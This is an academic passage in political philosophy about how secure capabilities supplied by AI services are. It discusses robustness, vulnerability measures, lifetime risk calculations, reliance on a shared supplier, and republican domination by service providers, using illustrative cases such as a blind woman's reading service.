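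These findings concern jobs in England, and losing an AI service may feel quite different. They also cover only risks that people know about, so they do not contradict Herington. Bao's self-respect is as safe as Carol's. But the findings make it harder to assess capabilities one at a time. Nussbaum includes the social bases of self-respect under affiliation, so a known threat to someone's job could weaken her capability for affiliation while she still has the job. An assessor could record that damage under affiliation without treating security as good in itself.

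### What justice can demand

Suppose Herington is right that an unknown risk does not affect a person's well-being if it never materialises. He allows that governments may still have a duty to protect people from grave risks, and a capability theorist has particular reasons to agree.

Capability theories already count facts that make no difference to how a life goes. A government might secretly put a woman on a list of people whom border guards must turn back. If she never wants to leave the country and dies without hearing of the list, her life goes exactly as it would have without it. Yet she lacks the capability to travel abroad, and under a capability theory of justice she has a claim to it. Someone who accepts this cannot dismiss the blind woman's insecurity merely because it has no effect on her experience.

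Governments must also act before anyone knows who will escape harm. If 10,000 people had Bao's defect, it would kill all but about 280 of them within ten years. A health minister could not justify refusing to screen for it by saying that the survivors would have lost nothing. Finally, Herington sets aside risks that other people impose because such risks may wrong a person even when they never harm her. A company that keeps the right to cut off a user who has no alternative might wrong her, whatever the effect on her well-being.

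These arguments don't show that governments should guarantee every capability. Daemen warns that a liberal state lets citizens form their own views of the good life, so it can't justify guaranteeing security just by showing that security helps people flourish on one such view. Some states have also restricted civil liberties for the sake of security, in response to terrorism and the coronavirus pandemic. A demand for security therefore needs support from an account of what citizens can claim from each other, such as Nussbaum's. Herington's conclusion matters more to someone judging how good a future is for the people in it. Someone who looks only at how those people's lives turn out will give no weight to a danger that nobody knew about and that never materialized.

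### Five conditions for a robust capability

Accepting that justice can demand security does not settle whether security is part of a capability or a separate requirement. Byskov, Kramm and Östlund (2023), in *Capabilities as Substantive Opportunities and the Robustness of Conversion Factors*, make it part of the capability. They take a capability to be a substantive opportunity, which means that nothing and nobody stands in the way of achieving the functioning, and they argue that a lack of robustness or security can call this into question. They name five conditions of robustness. Applied to the blind woman, the conditions come to roughly this:

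1. Noncompetition for finite capabilities: she can read her letter without someone else having to go without. She would not meet this condition if the company could serve only a limited number of people at once.
2. Permanence of enabling conversion factors: whatever lets her turn the service into reading will last, including her phone, her network connection and her skill with the camera.
3. Decisive control over the outcome and decisive preference over the choice: if she decides to have a letter read, she hears what it says, and nobody else decides which letters she hears.
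4. Content- and context-independence: she can read whatever she chooses, wherever she is. A service that read tax letters but refused complaints about the company would not be enough.
5. Non-dependency on favours: she does not need the company's goodwill to keep the service.

Byskov and colleagues distinguish two ways to use the list. On the binary view, a person has the capability only if she meets every condition, because any unmet condition leaves an obstacle to her opportunity. On the incremental view, an opportunity can be more or less substantive, so someone who falls short on one condition may still have a fairly substantive opportunity.

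Taken literally, the binary view would leave very few people with any capabilities, because almost no conversion factor is permanent and many opportunities, such as places at law school, are limited. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, also finds an all-or-nothing picture of capabilities unhelpful. She gives the example of women in rich countries, who can achieve professional success but are less likely to do so than equally talented men because various mechanisms are biased against them. These women don't lack the capability, but saying that they have it just as the men do would hide the bias.

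Robeyns uses "robustness" to mean the probability that someone who tries to use a capability will succeed. This can differ from the probability that she keeps it. For example, a reading service that misreads one letter in ten might be certain to run for decades, while one that reads perfectly might close next month. The incremental view can account for both defects, but it leaves open how serious they must be before a person falls below the threshold.

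### A treatment that the supplier could stop

The binary view is even harder to defend in medical cases. Suppose a man has several epileptic seizures a week until surgeons give him an AI-controlled implant that prevents them. He goes back to work and learns to drive. The manufacturer may switch off the software whenever it likes. If an insecure capability doesn't count as a capability, the implant has given him no new capability to work or drive, although he is plainly better off.

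If the manufacturer switches off the implant, the man's seizures return and he loses his job. The binary view implies that he has lost no capability, because he never had one. This is a strange result for a principle meant to protect people from losing support in this way.

Someone who treats security as part of a capability can avoid these results by adopting the incremental view. The man then has a partial capability, which is much better than none, and he loses it if the manufacturer withdraws the software. Another option is to specify how long each capability lasts, since Nussbaum's definition leaves that open. The man has the capability to get through this week without seizures, but not yet to hold a job for ten years. The assessor then has to decide which periods matter for the threshold.

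If security is a separate good, the assessor records the man's freedom from seizures as high and its security as low. The operation has greatly increased the first without reducing the second. She cannot tell from these two entries alone whether he has reached the threshold, so she also needs a rule. If she requires enough of both, the man is still below the threshold and has a claim to better protection, but she can still acknowledge that the implant helped him.

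The objection poses no difficulty for someone who thinks that security is only a means. The man has the capability today and will lose it if the manufacturer stops the software, so a guarantee is worth paying for if it prevents enough losses. But on this view, a patient with a guarantee and a patient without one are equally well off as long as both implants work, and if the manufacturer never stops the software, the patient without a guarantee never lacks anything. That conclusion fits Herington's view of well-being. It is harder to accept about justice, for the same reasons that the woman on the secret list had a claim.

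The three positions can lead to different decisions. Suppose a health service can afford either 1,000 implants that the manufacturer may switch off or 400 with a lifetime guarantee. On the binary view, the cheaper implants give nobody a capability, so the health service should buy the 400. If security is only a means, the choice depends on how likely the manufacturer is to switch the implants off. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it switches off every unguaranteed implant at the start, and that otherwise they all work for life. Buying the 1,000 then helps 800 people on average, and it remains the better choice until the chance of withdrawal passes 60%. The average doesn't show that all 1,000 patients would keep their implants or lose them together.

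An assessor who records security separately would compare a programme that leaves 1,000 people much better off but not yet secure with one that gives 400 people everything they need and leaves 600 still having seizures. She could reasonably choose the larger programme, since Wolff and de-Shalit warn against spending everything on getting a few people over a threshold. She might change her mind if patients who lost the implant would be worse off than before, for instance because they had given up a medicine that partly worked.

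The most defensible of these positions is to record security separately and require enough of it to meet the threshold, without making it part of the definition of a capability. This position is compatible with Herington's conclusion, because a claim to security need not depend on any loss of well-being. Even John, who closely connects security with well-being, suggests that security and capability are different concepts.

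In practice, the incremental view would often lead to the same verdict, that the man with the implant is better off than he was but still below the threshold. But a single measure of how substantive an opportunity is can hide why someone falls short. A patient who needs a better device, because his guaranteed implant stops only half his seizures, might get the same score as one who needs a better contract, because his implant works perfectly but has no guarantee.

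## Setting how secure is secure enough

If people must have enough security as well as enough of the capability itself, somebody has to decide how much is enough. To apply to the blind woman's case, a standard has to fix four quantities:

1. the chance that she loses the capability
2. the period over which an assessor measures that chance
3. how long a loss must last before it counts
4. what she has to give up to keep the chance that low

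A government might require, for example, that a blind person have at least a 95% chance of being able to read her post for the rest of her life, ignoring interruptions of under two days, and that this cost her no more than 3% of her income. If the government changes the probability, the period, the length of interruption it ignores or the cost limit, a service that met the standard may no longer meet it. These figures, and the risks in the calculations that follow, are illustrations, not estimates for a real service.

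### Level and security on one chart

Multiplying the level of a functioning by the probability of keeping it, as economists do to calculate an expected value, is a shortcut that can give the same score to people whose security differs. Suppose one blind woman has a service that reads everything, scored at 100, but has only a 60% chance of still having it next year. Another has a simpler device that reads only print, scored at 60, and is certain to keep it. Both have an "expected functioning" of 60.

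Wolff and de-Shalit reject this calculation because it hides the difference between the two cases, and they leave open whether there is a definite answer to who is better off. The calculation hides even more when there is a threshold. If the minimum is 50, the woman with the simpler device is certain to stay above it, while the other has a 40% chance of falling to nothing.

They suggest a bar chart instead, with one bar for each functioning. The bar's height is the person's present level of that functioning, and its width is her power to sustain that level if she tries. Someone at average risk for her society gets a bar of average width, and someone at higher risk gets a thinner one. For employment, a casual labourer has a thin bar, an employee of a medium-sized company an average one, and a tenured professor an extremely wide one. The blind woman's bar for reading is tall and thin. Wolff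 and de-Shalit offer the chart only as a schematic illustration, since an assessor can often judge the widths only roughly.

Users of the chart should not compare the bars' areas, because height times width gives expected functioning again. The widths are also relative to the society's average, so they would not show a risk that everyone shared. A threshold needs an absolute scale, such as the probability of keeping the capability for a stated number of years.

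To estimate that probability, an assessor can look at what has happened to people in similar positions. *Assessing capability instead of achieved functionings in risk analysis* (Murphy and Gardoni, 2010) quotes Wolff and de-Shalit's point that having a job today does not show whether it will last a day or a lifetime. But if young people or recent immigrants often move in and out of work, that is some reason to think their jobs are insecure. This method is harder to apply to AI services because they have a short history. A single company's decision can also end a service for all its users at once, so the trouble-free experience of a million users may provide little more evidence of security than that of one user.

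Murphy and Gardoni define risk as the probability that capabilities are reduced, and they explain why an assessor should look at more than functionings. Suppose a commuter can take three routes to work and always takes the same one. If an earthquake closes one of the others, she still gets to work as before, but she has fewer options. Similarly, a blind man who has three reading apps and uses only one will read as much as ever if another shuts down, but he will be closer to being unable to read.

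### How economists measure vulnerability to poverty

Economists face a similar problem when they study people who are not poor but could easily become poor. Calvo and Dercon (2005), in *Measuring Individual Vulnerability*, propose a measure that ignores how far above the poverty line people might rise. In their example, poor households buy a weekly lottery ticket with a 0.001% chance of winning $10,000. On some earlier measures, the households would become less vulnerable if the state raised the prize to $10 million. Calvo and Dercon think this is absurd, because the households would be just as likely to go hungry.

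They begin by listing a person's possible futures and expressing her outcome in each as a share of the poverty line. They call this share x, and count anything above the line as exactly 1. In one version, vulnerability is

V = 1 − E[x^α]

Here E is the average over the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A lower α gives more weight to risk. V is 0 for someone certain to stay at or above the line, and 1 for someone certain to have nothing.

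The measure also works for other dimensions of well-being. Suppose the blind woman has a 90% chance of staying above the threshold for reading and a 10% chance of falling to a quarter of it. With α at one half, her vulnerability is 1 − (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), or 0.05. A man who is certain to have 90% of the threshold scores almost the same, 0.051. She would have more than he does on average, 92.5% of the threshold, but her risk of a large fall raises her score.

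Capping removes one fault of expected functioning, because excellent service in good years can no longer make up for losing the service in a bad one. But V still combines level and probability below the threshold, so the scores do not show that the woman needs a firmer contract and the man needs a better device. V is therefore more useful for deciding whom to help first than what help to give.

An assessor who wants a cut-off also has to choose a number, and economists have chosen very different ones. Pritchett, Suryahadi and Sumarto (2000), in *Quantifying vulnerability to poverty*, call a household vulnerable if it has a 50% or higher chance of at least one spell of poverty in the near future. Using a poverty line that made 20% of people in Indonesia poor, they found that roughly 30% to 50% of households there were vulnerable. An article from UNU-WIDER, a United Nations institute for development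 economics, uses a much stricter cut-off, counting people as middle class only if their chance of falling into poverty is 10% or less.

The article uses 10% because that was the average rate at which people in Latin America had fallen into poverty over fifteen years. This is a reasonable way to describe a middle class, but it makes a poor standard of justice because the average would rise if life across the region became more precarious. People could then face more risk and still count as secure.

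A single cut-off also groups together people in different positions. *Degrees of vulnerability to poverty* (Prieto, 2024) divides Chileans who are not poor into those at high, moderate and low risk of becoming poor the next year. It sets the dividing lines at incomes of $9.90 and $20 per person per day, at 2011 purchasing power, whereas the World Bank had used a single line of $13. Prieto argues that earlier research counted too few people as at risk, and that vulnerable people misclassified as middle class have less access to anti-poverty programmes. A standard for AI-supplied capabilities could likewise have an intermediate category for people who are not secure but whose case is less urgent.

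### From a yearly risk to a lifetime

A 10% chance of losing a capability means little unless we know the period it covers. Suppose that each year, a person who still has a capability has the same chance h of permanently losing it. The probability that she still has it after one year is 1 − h, and after T years it is (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance of loss | Kept for 10 years | Kept for 30 years | Kept for 80 years | Kept for 1,000 years |
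|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 20% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 45% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 86% | 67% | 0.7% |
| 0.064% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 53% |

Even a 0.5% yearly risk of losing a capability means a one-in-three chance of losing it over an 80-year life. For a newborn to have a 95% chance of keeping it for 80 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.064%, or one in 1,560.

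Under the same model, the secure period shrinks quickly as the standard rises. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses this model to study how AI agents fare on long tasks. The period over which the chance of success stays at p or better is ln(p)/ln(q) times as long as the period for q. At a yearly risk of 2%, the blind woman has an even chance of keeping her service for 34 years. Her chance stays at 80% or better for only 11 years, and at 95% or better for only two and a half, so she could be fairly confident of having the service for a short course but not for a law degree.

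Real risks are rarely constant. A new company may be most likely to fail in its first few years, and an old one may become riskier after a takeover. An assessor can still multiply the yearly chances of survival, using a different figure for each year.

### What a fallback adds and what it costs

Now suppose the yearly risk of losing the service is 2%, but the woman has a fallback, such as braille or a human reader, that works nine times in ten. She loses the ability to read only if both fail, a 0.2% chance each year. Her chance of keeping the ability for 80 years rises from about 20% to 85%. This calculation assumes that after each failure she finds another service, which she might also lose. The nine-in-ten figure is an assumption for this example and isn't evidence of how often fallbacks work in practice.

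Further improvements add less. If she cut the remaining risk by another nine-tenths, to 0.02% a year, the 80-year figure would rise from 85% to 98%. That is a gain of 13 percentage points, compared with 65 from the first reduction, though it might be just as hard to achieve.

This is why a standard has to include the fourth quantity, the sacrifice that Wolff and de-Shalit count as part of a person's prospects. If she needs two hours of practice a week to keep up her braille, she will spend about 5,200 hours on it over fifty years. Another woman might reach the same 85% because her local library provides a reader. Their bars on the chart would be identical, even though the first woman gives up her evenings to stay secure.

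An assessor could handle this by limiting the money, time and damage to other capabilities that meeting the standard may require. If the woman could reach 95% only by exceeding the limit, she would not have met the standard, even if she chose to exceed it. Otherwise a government could make its citizens count as secure by leaving them to secure their own capabilities, whatever they had to give up.

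### Why permanent security is almost impossible

The last column of the table shows the effect of a constant risk over a very long period. For any yearly risk above zero, (1 − h)^T approaches zero as T grows. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, concludes that anything with a constant yearly risk has no chance of surviving forever, whether it is a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive.

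A capability has a chance of never being lost only if the yearly risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough. The chance of getting through a year with risk h is 1 − h, which is never larger than e^(−h), where e is about 2.718. So the chance of surviving a series of yearly risks h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on is never larger than e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)). The chance of never losing the capability is therefore zero if the risks add up to infinity, but it is above zero if they have a finite total and no single year brings certain loss. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of human lifespans, gives the same condition, that an event has a positive probability of never happening if the accumulated hazard stays finite.

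Risks can fall every year and still add up to infinity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first three is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and the chance of surviving the first n is 1/(n + 1). In ordinary arithmetic, the chance of surviving them all is zero, although the paper uses an extended number system in which it is infinitely small.

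The difference can be hard to notice over any period that matters to people. Suppose the yearly risk of losing a capability starts at 2% and falls to 2%/2 in the second year, 2%/3 in the third, and so on. These risks add up to infinity, so the capability is certain to be lost eventually. Yet the chance of keeping it for 80 years would be about 91%, and the chance of still having it would take some 600 trillion years to fall to one half. If the risk fell as the square of the year, to 2%/4 in the second year and 2%/9 in the third, the chance of never losing the capability would be about 97%.

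Making copies is one way to reduce the risk. Eubanks imagines someone who stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of surviving each year. If the owner adds one drive a year and replaces any that fail, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. This only works if the drives fail independently. If there is a constant chance, however small, that one event destroys all of them, the probability of lasting forever is zero again. Backup copies of an AI system would have the same weakness if one government could order all of them shut down.

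### A lifetime, a generation or all future time

A person's claim to security naturally covers the rest of her life, since she doesn't need it for longer. A shorter period, such as the length of a degree, can be used to judge whether she can carry out a particular plan, but she might be secure for that long and still expect to lose the ability to read in old age.

A lifetime standard allows a higher yearly risk for older people if an assessor applies it only to the years they have left. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, someone who expects to live ten more years has a 95% chance of keeping the capability, which meets a 95% standard. For a newborn to meet the same standard, the yearly risk would have to be about eight times lower. A company could therefore meet the standard while exposing its oldest users to much more risk each year than its youngest, even though the old may be least able to adapt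 to a loss. Limiting the yearly risk as well as the lifetime risk would prevent this.

A generation, perhaps thirty years, is a more useful period for planning institutions. A parliament may need that long to train human readers or build a public alternative, and parents care about what their children will be able to do. But the chance of keeping a capability through several generations is lower than the chance of keeping it through each one. Suppose ten people live for 80 years one after another, and each has a 95% chance of keeping a capability throughout life if it is still available when they are born. The chance that the capability lasts through all ten lives is only about 60%, and the last person might be born into a society that has already lost it.

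If people can restore what an earlier generation lost, each generation can meet the standard separately. If the loss is irreversible, because nobody remembers how to do the work or because whoever controls the system will not give it up, a risk that seems acceptable over one lifetime becomes serious over ten lifetimes. A lifetime is the right period for judging what a living person can claim, but a judgment about a whole future must also cover later lives.

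### Interruptions and permanent losses

The losses discussed so far have been permanent, but many failures last only minutes or hours. Suppliers often state reliability as the share of time a service is available. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Those hours are usually harmless to someone who uses AI for legal advice, but without a backup they would be fatal to someone who needs an AI-controlled machine to breathe.

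The 99.9% figure can also mean the chance of keeping the service each year, which is very different from availability. With 99.9% availability, a person goes without the service for about 29 days over an 80-year life, spread across the decades. If people instead face a 0.1% chance each year of losing it permanently, about 92% keep the service for all 80 years, and the other 8% go without it for about 40 years on average.

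The length of each interruption also matters, and an annual average doesn't show it. The same 8.8 hours could be one long failure or more than 500 failures of a minute each. A breathing machine with a four-hour battery would keep working through the short failures but not the long one.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) derives a condition for surviving interruptions in a space settlement, where people depend on machines for air, water and food. Detecting a fault, isolating it and restoring the service must take less time than the relevant reserve lasts. One kind of reserve cannot replace another, so a full tank of clean water does not help with a loss of pressure. A hull breach requires decisions within minutes, a gas-processing failure allows hours or days, and replacing a crop takes months.

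The settlers also have to rebuild their reserves before the next failure. Turyshev gives the example of a waste-water plant that breaks down for ten days in every 35. It has to handle 35 days' waste in the 25 days when it works, so it needs at least 1.4 times the normal capacity. If a blind lawyer's reading service failed in the same pattern, she would have to read 1.4 times as much as usual on the days it worked to keep up. Her capability to practise law might be inadequate even though the service always resumed.

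Data on poverty show a similar problem with averages. The World Economic Forum (2016) reports that about half of households in Tajikistan were never poor over four quarters, 10% were always poor, and 40% moved in and out of poverty. A survey in one quarter could not distinguish households that were always poor from those that were poor only some of the time. An assessor of AI-supplied capabilities would likewise need to follow the same users over time.

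A standard can treat short and long losses differently by using two thresholds. Murphy and Gardoni's earlier paper, *The Acceptability and the Tolerability of Societal Risks* (2007), does this for natural and man-made hazards. Ideally, people's capabilities should never fall below the higher threshold, but a fall may be tolerable if it is temporary and reversible. The lower threshold is an absolute minimum that nobody should fall below, even briefly. After an earthquake, for instance, people may live in temporary housing during the emergency, but it is not tolerable for them to stay there for long or to be homeless for any length of time.

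For the blind woman, the higher threshold might be reading her own post privately whenever she wants. If the service failed for three days and a neighbour read to her, she would fall below that threshold but stay above the minimum. If she could not tell which of two medicine bottles held her heart pills, she would fall below the minimum. The assessor also has to ask whether the consequences are reversible, since an outage of a few hours could make her miss the deadline for a tax appeal and lose her right to appeal, even if the service returned the same evening.

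Murphy and Gardoni leave to democratic decision how small the chance of falling below each threshold should be, as Nussbaum does with the level of her thresholds. Citizens could reasonably demand a far smaller chance of falling below the absolute minimum than of falling below the higher threshold.

### Ten capabilities and one supplier

Nussbaum requires every person to reach the threshold in all ten central capabilities, so when AI supplies several of them, their combined risk of failure matters. Suppose each of the ten depends on an AI service from a different supplier, and each service has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten capabilities survive the year is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If one supplier with the same 1% risk provides all ten, the chance is 99%.

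| Illustration | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| All ten capabilities survive the year | 90% | 99% |
| Exactly one is lost | 9% | 0% |
| All ten are lost | about 1 in 10^20 | 1% |
| Average number lost | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If one supplier supports all ten of a person's capabilities, every failure takes away her reading, her medical care, her contact with other people and everything else at once. With separate suppliers, she would probably lose one capability and still have nine others to help her recover it. For example, she could ask a friend to find her a new reading service if she could still contact friends. An assessor who asks only whether she keeps all ten capabilities would nevertheless prefer the shared supplier.

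The difference grows over a lifetime. If failures can't be repaired, a person with ten separate suppliers has almost no chance of keeping all ten capabilities for 80 years, but only about a 0.3% chance of losing them all in that time. With the shared supplier, she has a 45% chance of keeping them all and a 55% chance of losing them all.

The rule gives the wrong answer because it treats losing ten capabilities as no worse than losing one. Nussbaum is right that a surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another, but ten shortfalls can still be worse than one. Averaging does not solve the problem either, because both arrangements lose an average of a tenth of a capability a year.

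Murphy and Gardoni, like Nussbaum, suggest that each capability should meet its own threshold, but their lower threshold, the absolute minimum, could also help limit catastrophic losses. A government could add to it the condition that nobody should lose most of her central capabilities at once, and set the permitted chance of this at, say, one in 10,000 a year. The ten separate suppliers would easily meet this condition, but with the shared supplier the chance would be a hundred times the permitted level.

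The requirement to keep all ten capabilities is still useful because it shows how demanding Nussbaum's standard is. If a person has a 95% chance of keeping each capability for life, and the risks are independent, she has only a 60% chance of keeping all ten. To raise that to 95%, the yearly risk of losing each capability would have to be about 0.0064%, or one in 15,600. A government that found this impossible could accept some losses of a single capability, provided people could recover from them quickly.

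A shared supplier is also more dangerous for a society. If a million people each face an independent 1% risk of losing a capability each year, about 10,000 of them lose it every year, and the other 990,000 can help. If they all rely on one company, nobody loses the capability in most years, but all million lose it in the year the company fails, and none of them has a working service to share.

Ten suppliers are not necessarily better than one. A large company might have the money to reduce its yearly risk to 0.01%, while ten small ones each stayed at 1%. The large company would then just meet the condition of one in 10,000, and its users would suffer far fewer losses. If its risk were 0.1% instead, the choice would be between about a 10% chance each year of losing at least one capability with the small companies and a 0.1% chance of losing them all with the large one. An assessor would have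 to judge how much worse it would be to lose them all, and how easily people could recover from losing one.

The ten suppliers may also not be independent. Suppose that they all run on the same underlying AI model, and that its failure accounts for half of each supplier's 1% risk. The chance that all ten services survive the year is then about 95%, higher than the 90% for independent suppliers. But each year there is also a 0.5% chance that the model fails and all ten services fail together. Over 80 years, the chance of this happening at least once is about one in three. An assessor therefore has to find out which model, data centre or government the suppliers have in common before multiplying their risks together.

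## Finding out who can withdraw the capability

Suppose an assessor has estimated all these risks and gives the blind woman a 99% chance of keeping her reading service for life. The chance might be that high because the law forbids the company to cut her off, or because the company's founder has a blind sister and would hate to close the service. The woman is equally likely to keep reading her post either way, but if only the founder's kindness protects her, she depends on the founder's permission to read it.

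Philosophers in the republican tradition think this difference matters in itself. The tradition goes back to ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree even if his master left him alone. Republicans call the slave's condition domination, which means that someone else has the power to interfere in a person's choices and the person can't control that power, even if it is never used. If they are right, an assessor needs to know who can withdraw a capability as well as how likely they are to do it.

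### Preferences that decide the outcome

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, connects this tradition with Sen's account of capability. He was answering G. A. Cohen, who accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of human life, in which people do well only if they achieve most things by their own choice and effort. If Sen held that view, it would count against nearly every AI-supplied capability, because the AI system does much of the work.

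Pettit replies that freedom requires a person's preference to decide the outcome, but she need not act herself. He uses Sen's example of doctors who think a treatment would improve an unconscious patient's chances but withhold it because they know he would refuse it. The patient's preference decides what happens even though he does nothing. Similarly, relying on a service in which software does the reading doesn't in itself threaten the woman's freedom.

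To have control, people must get what they want because they want it, and not by luck. Pettit allows helpers to act on their own guess about what someone wants, as long as that person would change the arrangement if the guess were bad. The man who forwards his official letters to an AI agent may not meet even this loose condition. If he cannot tell whether the replies say what he would want, he cannot correct the agent when it goes wrong. A short summary of each reply, in words he can follow, might give him enough control without his having to learn to write the letters himself.

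Pettit adds that a free person's preference must decide the outcome, whatever she prefers. Someone who wants A and gets it isn't free if she would still have got A had she wanted B. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. If an AI agent will accept an insurer's offer on a customer's request but refuses to draft an appeal, the customer isn't free in this sense, even if she is happy with the offer.

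Finally, the preference must decide the outcome whether or not others are willing to let it. Pettit calls a preference favour-dependent if it decides the outcome only while someone more powerful allows it to. If favour-dependence didn't matter, he argues, people with interfering masters could free themselves by learning to flatter them, or by getting used to hiding what they do. He finds this as absurd as the idea that a prisoner could free himself by coming to like his cell.

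Pettit's main example is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. He hires excellent teachers, subsidises helicopters for public use and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. Pettit stipulates that the ruler will probably remain generous. The subjects therefore have good prospects of functioning well, but Pettit denies that they have the corresponding capabilities, because nothing obliges the ruler to continue. An AI company that gave away first-rate medical advice, teaching and translation would be in much the same position.

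Cohen would not accept this, because he thinks a person has access to anything he actually has, however he came to have it. Pettit responds with a variation in which the subjects can improve their prospects further by fawning on the ruler and his favourites. He grants that fawning may be better than starving, but thinks that in normal circumstances no gain in prospects would justify it.

The example shows that the subjects lack something valuable, but it is less convincing as proof that they have no capabilities at all. Saying so would be as strange as telling the man with the epilepsy implant that he has gained none. Pettit himself says that the subjects are much better off than before and that favour-dependence comes in degrees.

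### Sen's disabled person and three AI versions

Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, agrees that dependence on others' favour matters but denies that it should replace the question of what people can actually do. He compares three situations of a disabled person who cannot leave her house without help. In the first, nobody helps her, so she stays in. In the second, a social security system or volunteers always provide helpers, and she goes out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her.

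By the capability test, she can go out with either the helpers or the servants. By the republican test, as Sen understands it, she is unfree both without help and with the helpers, because their help depends on a particular system or on people's goodwill. He thinks a theory that used only the republican test would imply that setting up social services makes no difference to disabled people's freedom. But he accepts that there is a real difference between the helpers and the servants, which the republican test captures and the capability test does not. He concludes that freedom has several aspects and that a theory of justice can take account of each.

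Sen's example includes both volunteers, who can stop coming when they please, and helpers provided by a social security system, which may give the disabled person a legal right to a helper and a tribunal to complain to. Qizilbash's *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* quotes an earlier version of the example that has only volunteers. Pettit's argument applies more clearly to volunteers than to a system whose officials have to follow rules. An AI version of the example should therefore distinguish between the two kinds of help.

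| The blind woman's situation | Can she read her post? | Can she read it without anyone's favour? |
|---|---|---|
| She has no AI service and nobody reads to her | No | No |
| A company provides a service that it may end at will | Yes | No |
| A public body provides a service and she can enforce her right to it | Yes | Largely |
| A program on her own device reads to her, and nobody else can switch it off | Yes | Yes |

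The tests give the most clearly different results for the company's service. An assessor using only the capability test would see no reason to improve the woman's position, while one using only the domination test would see no reason to prefer it to having no service. Sen sets aside the freedom of the servants who must obey. An ordinary reading program presumably doesn't raise that question.

Qizilbash suggests that an assessor could detect the difference with the capability test alone by looking at more than one capability. A person whose self-respect requires her not to depend on volunteers can go out with their help, but she loses some of her capability for self-respect. This addition helps, and Nussbaum's list already includes the social bases of self-respect. But the assessor may still miss a user who feels no loss of self-respect because she doesn't know that the company could cut her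 off, though on Pettit's view she is just as dependent.

The tests can also lead to different recommendations once an assessor considers the future. Suppose the company's service has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, while the program runs on a discontinued device that has a 5% chance of breaking each year. Over ten years, the woman has a 99% chance of keeping the service but only a 60% chance of keeping the device. Pettit thinks it plausible that, in normal circumstances, nobody should give up capabilities for better prospects, but that seems too strong here because a broken device would leave her unable to read at all. If she can have both, she can use the service every day and keep the device as a backup, which leaves the company with much less power over her.

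### Whether only the probability matters

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think republicans misdescribe what is wrong with domination. They defend negative freedom, which is the absence of interference by other people. Republicans usually object that this view would count a slave with a kindly master as free. According to *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020), Carter and Kramer reply that the master would interfere if the slave stopped being subservient. They add that, other things being equal, people under someone's power are more likely to be constrained, and that this is enough to make them less free.

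Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, concludes that republicans and defenders of negative freedom define freedom differently but will give very similar answers when asked who is freer than whom, or whether someone's freedom has shrunk. He allows that this may be because domination and likely interference are separate but usually occur together.

According to the criticism, the company's discretion matters to the blind woman only because it makes withdrawal more likely or restricts what she can safely do. If the company cuts off users who criticise it, she can't both criticise it and keep reading her post, and a defender of negative freedom can already count that as a loss. If the company would never cut her off whatever she did, she has lost nothing on this view. The assessor would then read the terms of service only as evidence of how likely she is to lose the capability.

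In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the republican answer by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* someone who already has power over you to interfere, or it may be possible *that* someone will acquire such power. Both are worrying in proportion to their probability. But if someone already has the power, you have a further complaint, however unlikely they are to use it. For example, an employee whose boss could fire her for her political opinions speaks only with the boss's permission, even if the boss lets her speak freely at election time.

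Pettit uses the distinction to answer the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that the republican view makes domination inescapable because some group of people could always band together against you. Pettit replies that a group that hasn't formed, and whose members don't know what they could do together, has no power over anyone yet. An assessor can therefore treat a future alliance of hackers as a risk and the company's present right to close the service as domination.

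Republicans, however, find it difficult to keep probability out of their account of freedom altogether. Pettit's test for enough protection is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. He accepts that the law need not provide all of this protection, since social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to restrain the powerful. But it is hard to see how a norm could be enough without making interference unlikely. The political theorists Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett propose instead that a person is free if she can ignore the possibility that the powerful party is the type that would want to interfere. Jafarov and Huseynli argue in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability* that this proposal also fails to show that freedom does not depend on probability.

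Goldwater instead thinks that a slave's master is always interfering, just as prison walls restrict a prisoner who sits still and never touches them. A law against painting houses white likewise restricts owners who never buy white paint. His view fits well with a rule that forbids users from having the service read certain documents, because the rule restricts even users who have no such documents. It fits less well with a clause that lets the company close the service one day, because the clause blocks nothing while the service runs.

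The republican answer is most useful for directing attention to why withdrawal is unlikely. If the law protects the woman, she can sue the company or publish a scathing review and still expect to read tomorrow's post. If the founder's affection protects her, she has a reason to stay on good terms with the founder. That protection may also end for reasons that have nothing to do with her, such as a sale of the company.

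Carter and Pettit do disagree about the rare supplier who would put up with anything and will never change. Their dispute resembles the one over Bao's undiscovered heart defect. Someone who judges only how the woman's life turns out can ignore the dispute. But anyone whose theory of justice counts the secret list at the border has a reason to count the supplier's power too. For most real services, an assessor cannot establish that the supplier is this devoted, because the companies are young and their future owners are unknown. She can at least read the contract to see what power the supplier has, so she has good reason to ask about power even if she agrees with Carter.

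### Farmers, doctors and power stations

Everyone depends on other people for food, medicine and electricity. A critic may say that if dependence makes a person unfree, nobody has ever been free, and AI services add nothing new. Sen makes the milder point that complete independence from others' help and goodwill is hard to achieve and sometimes not the most important thing.

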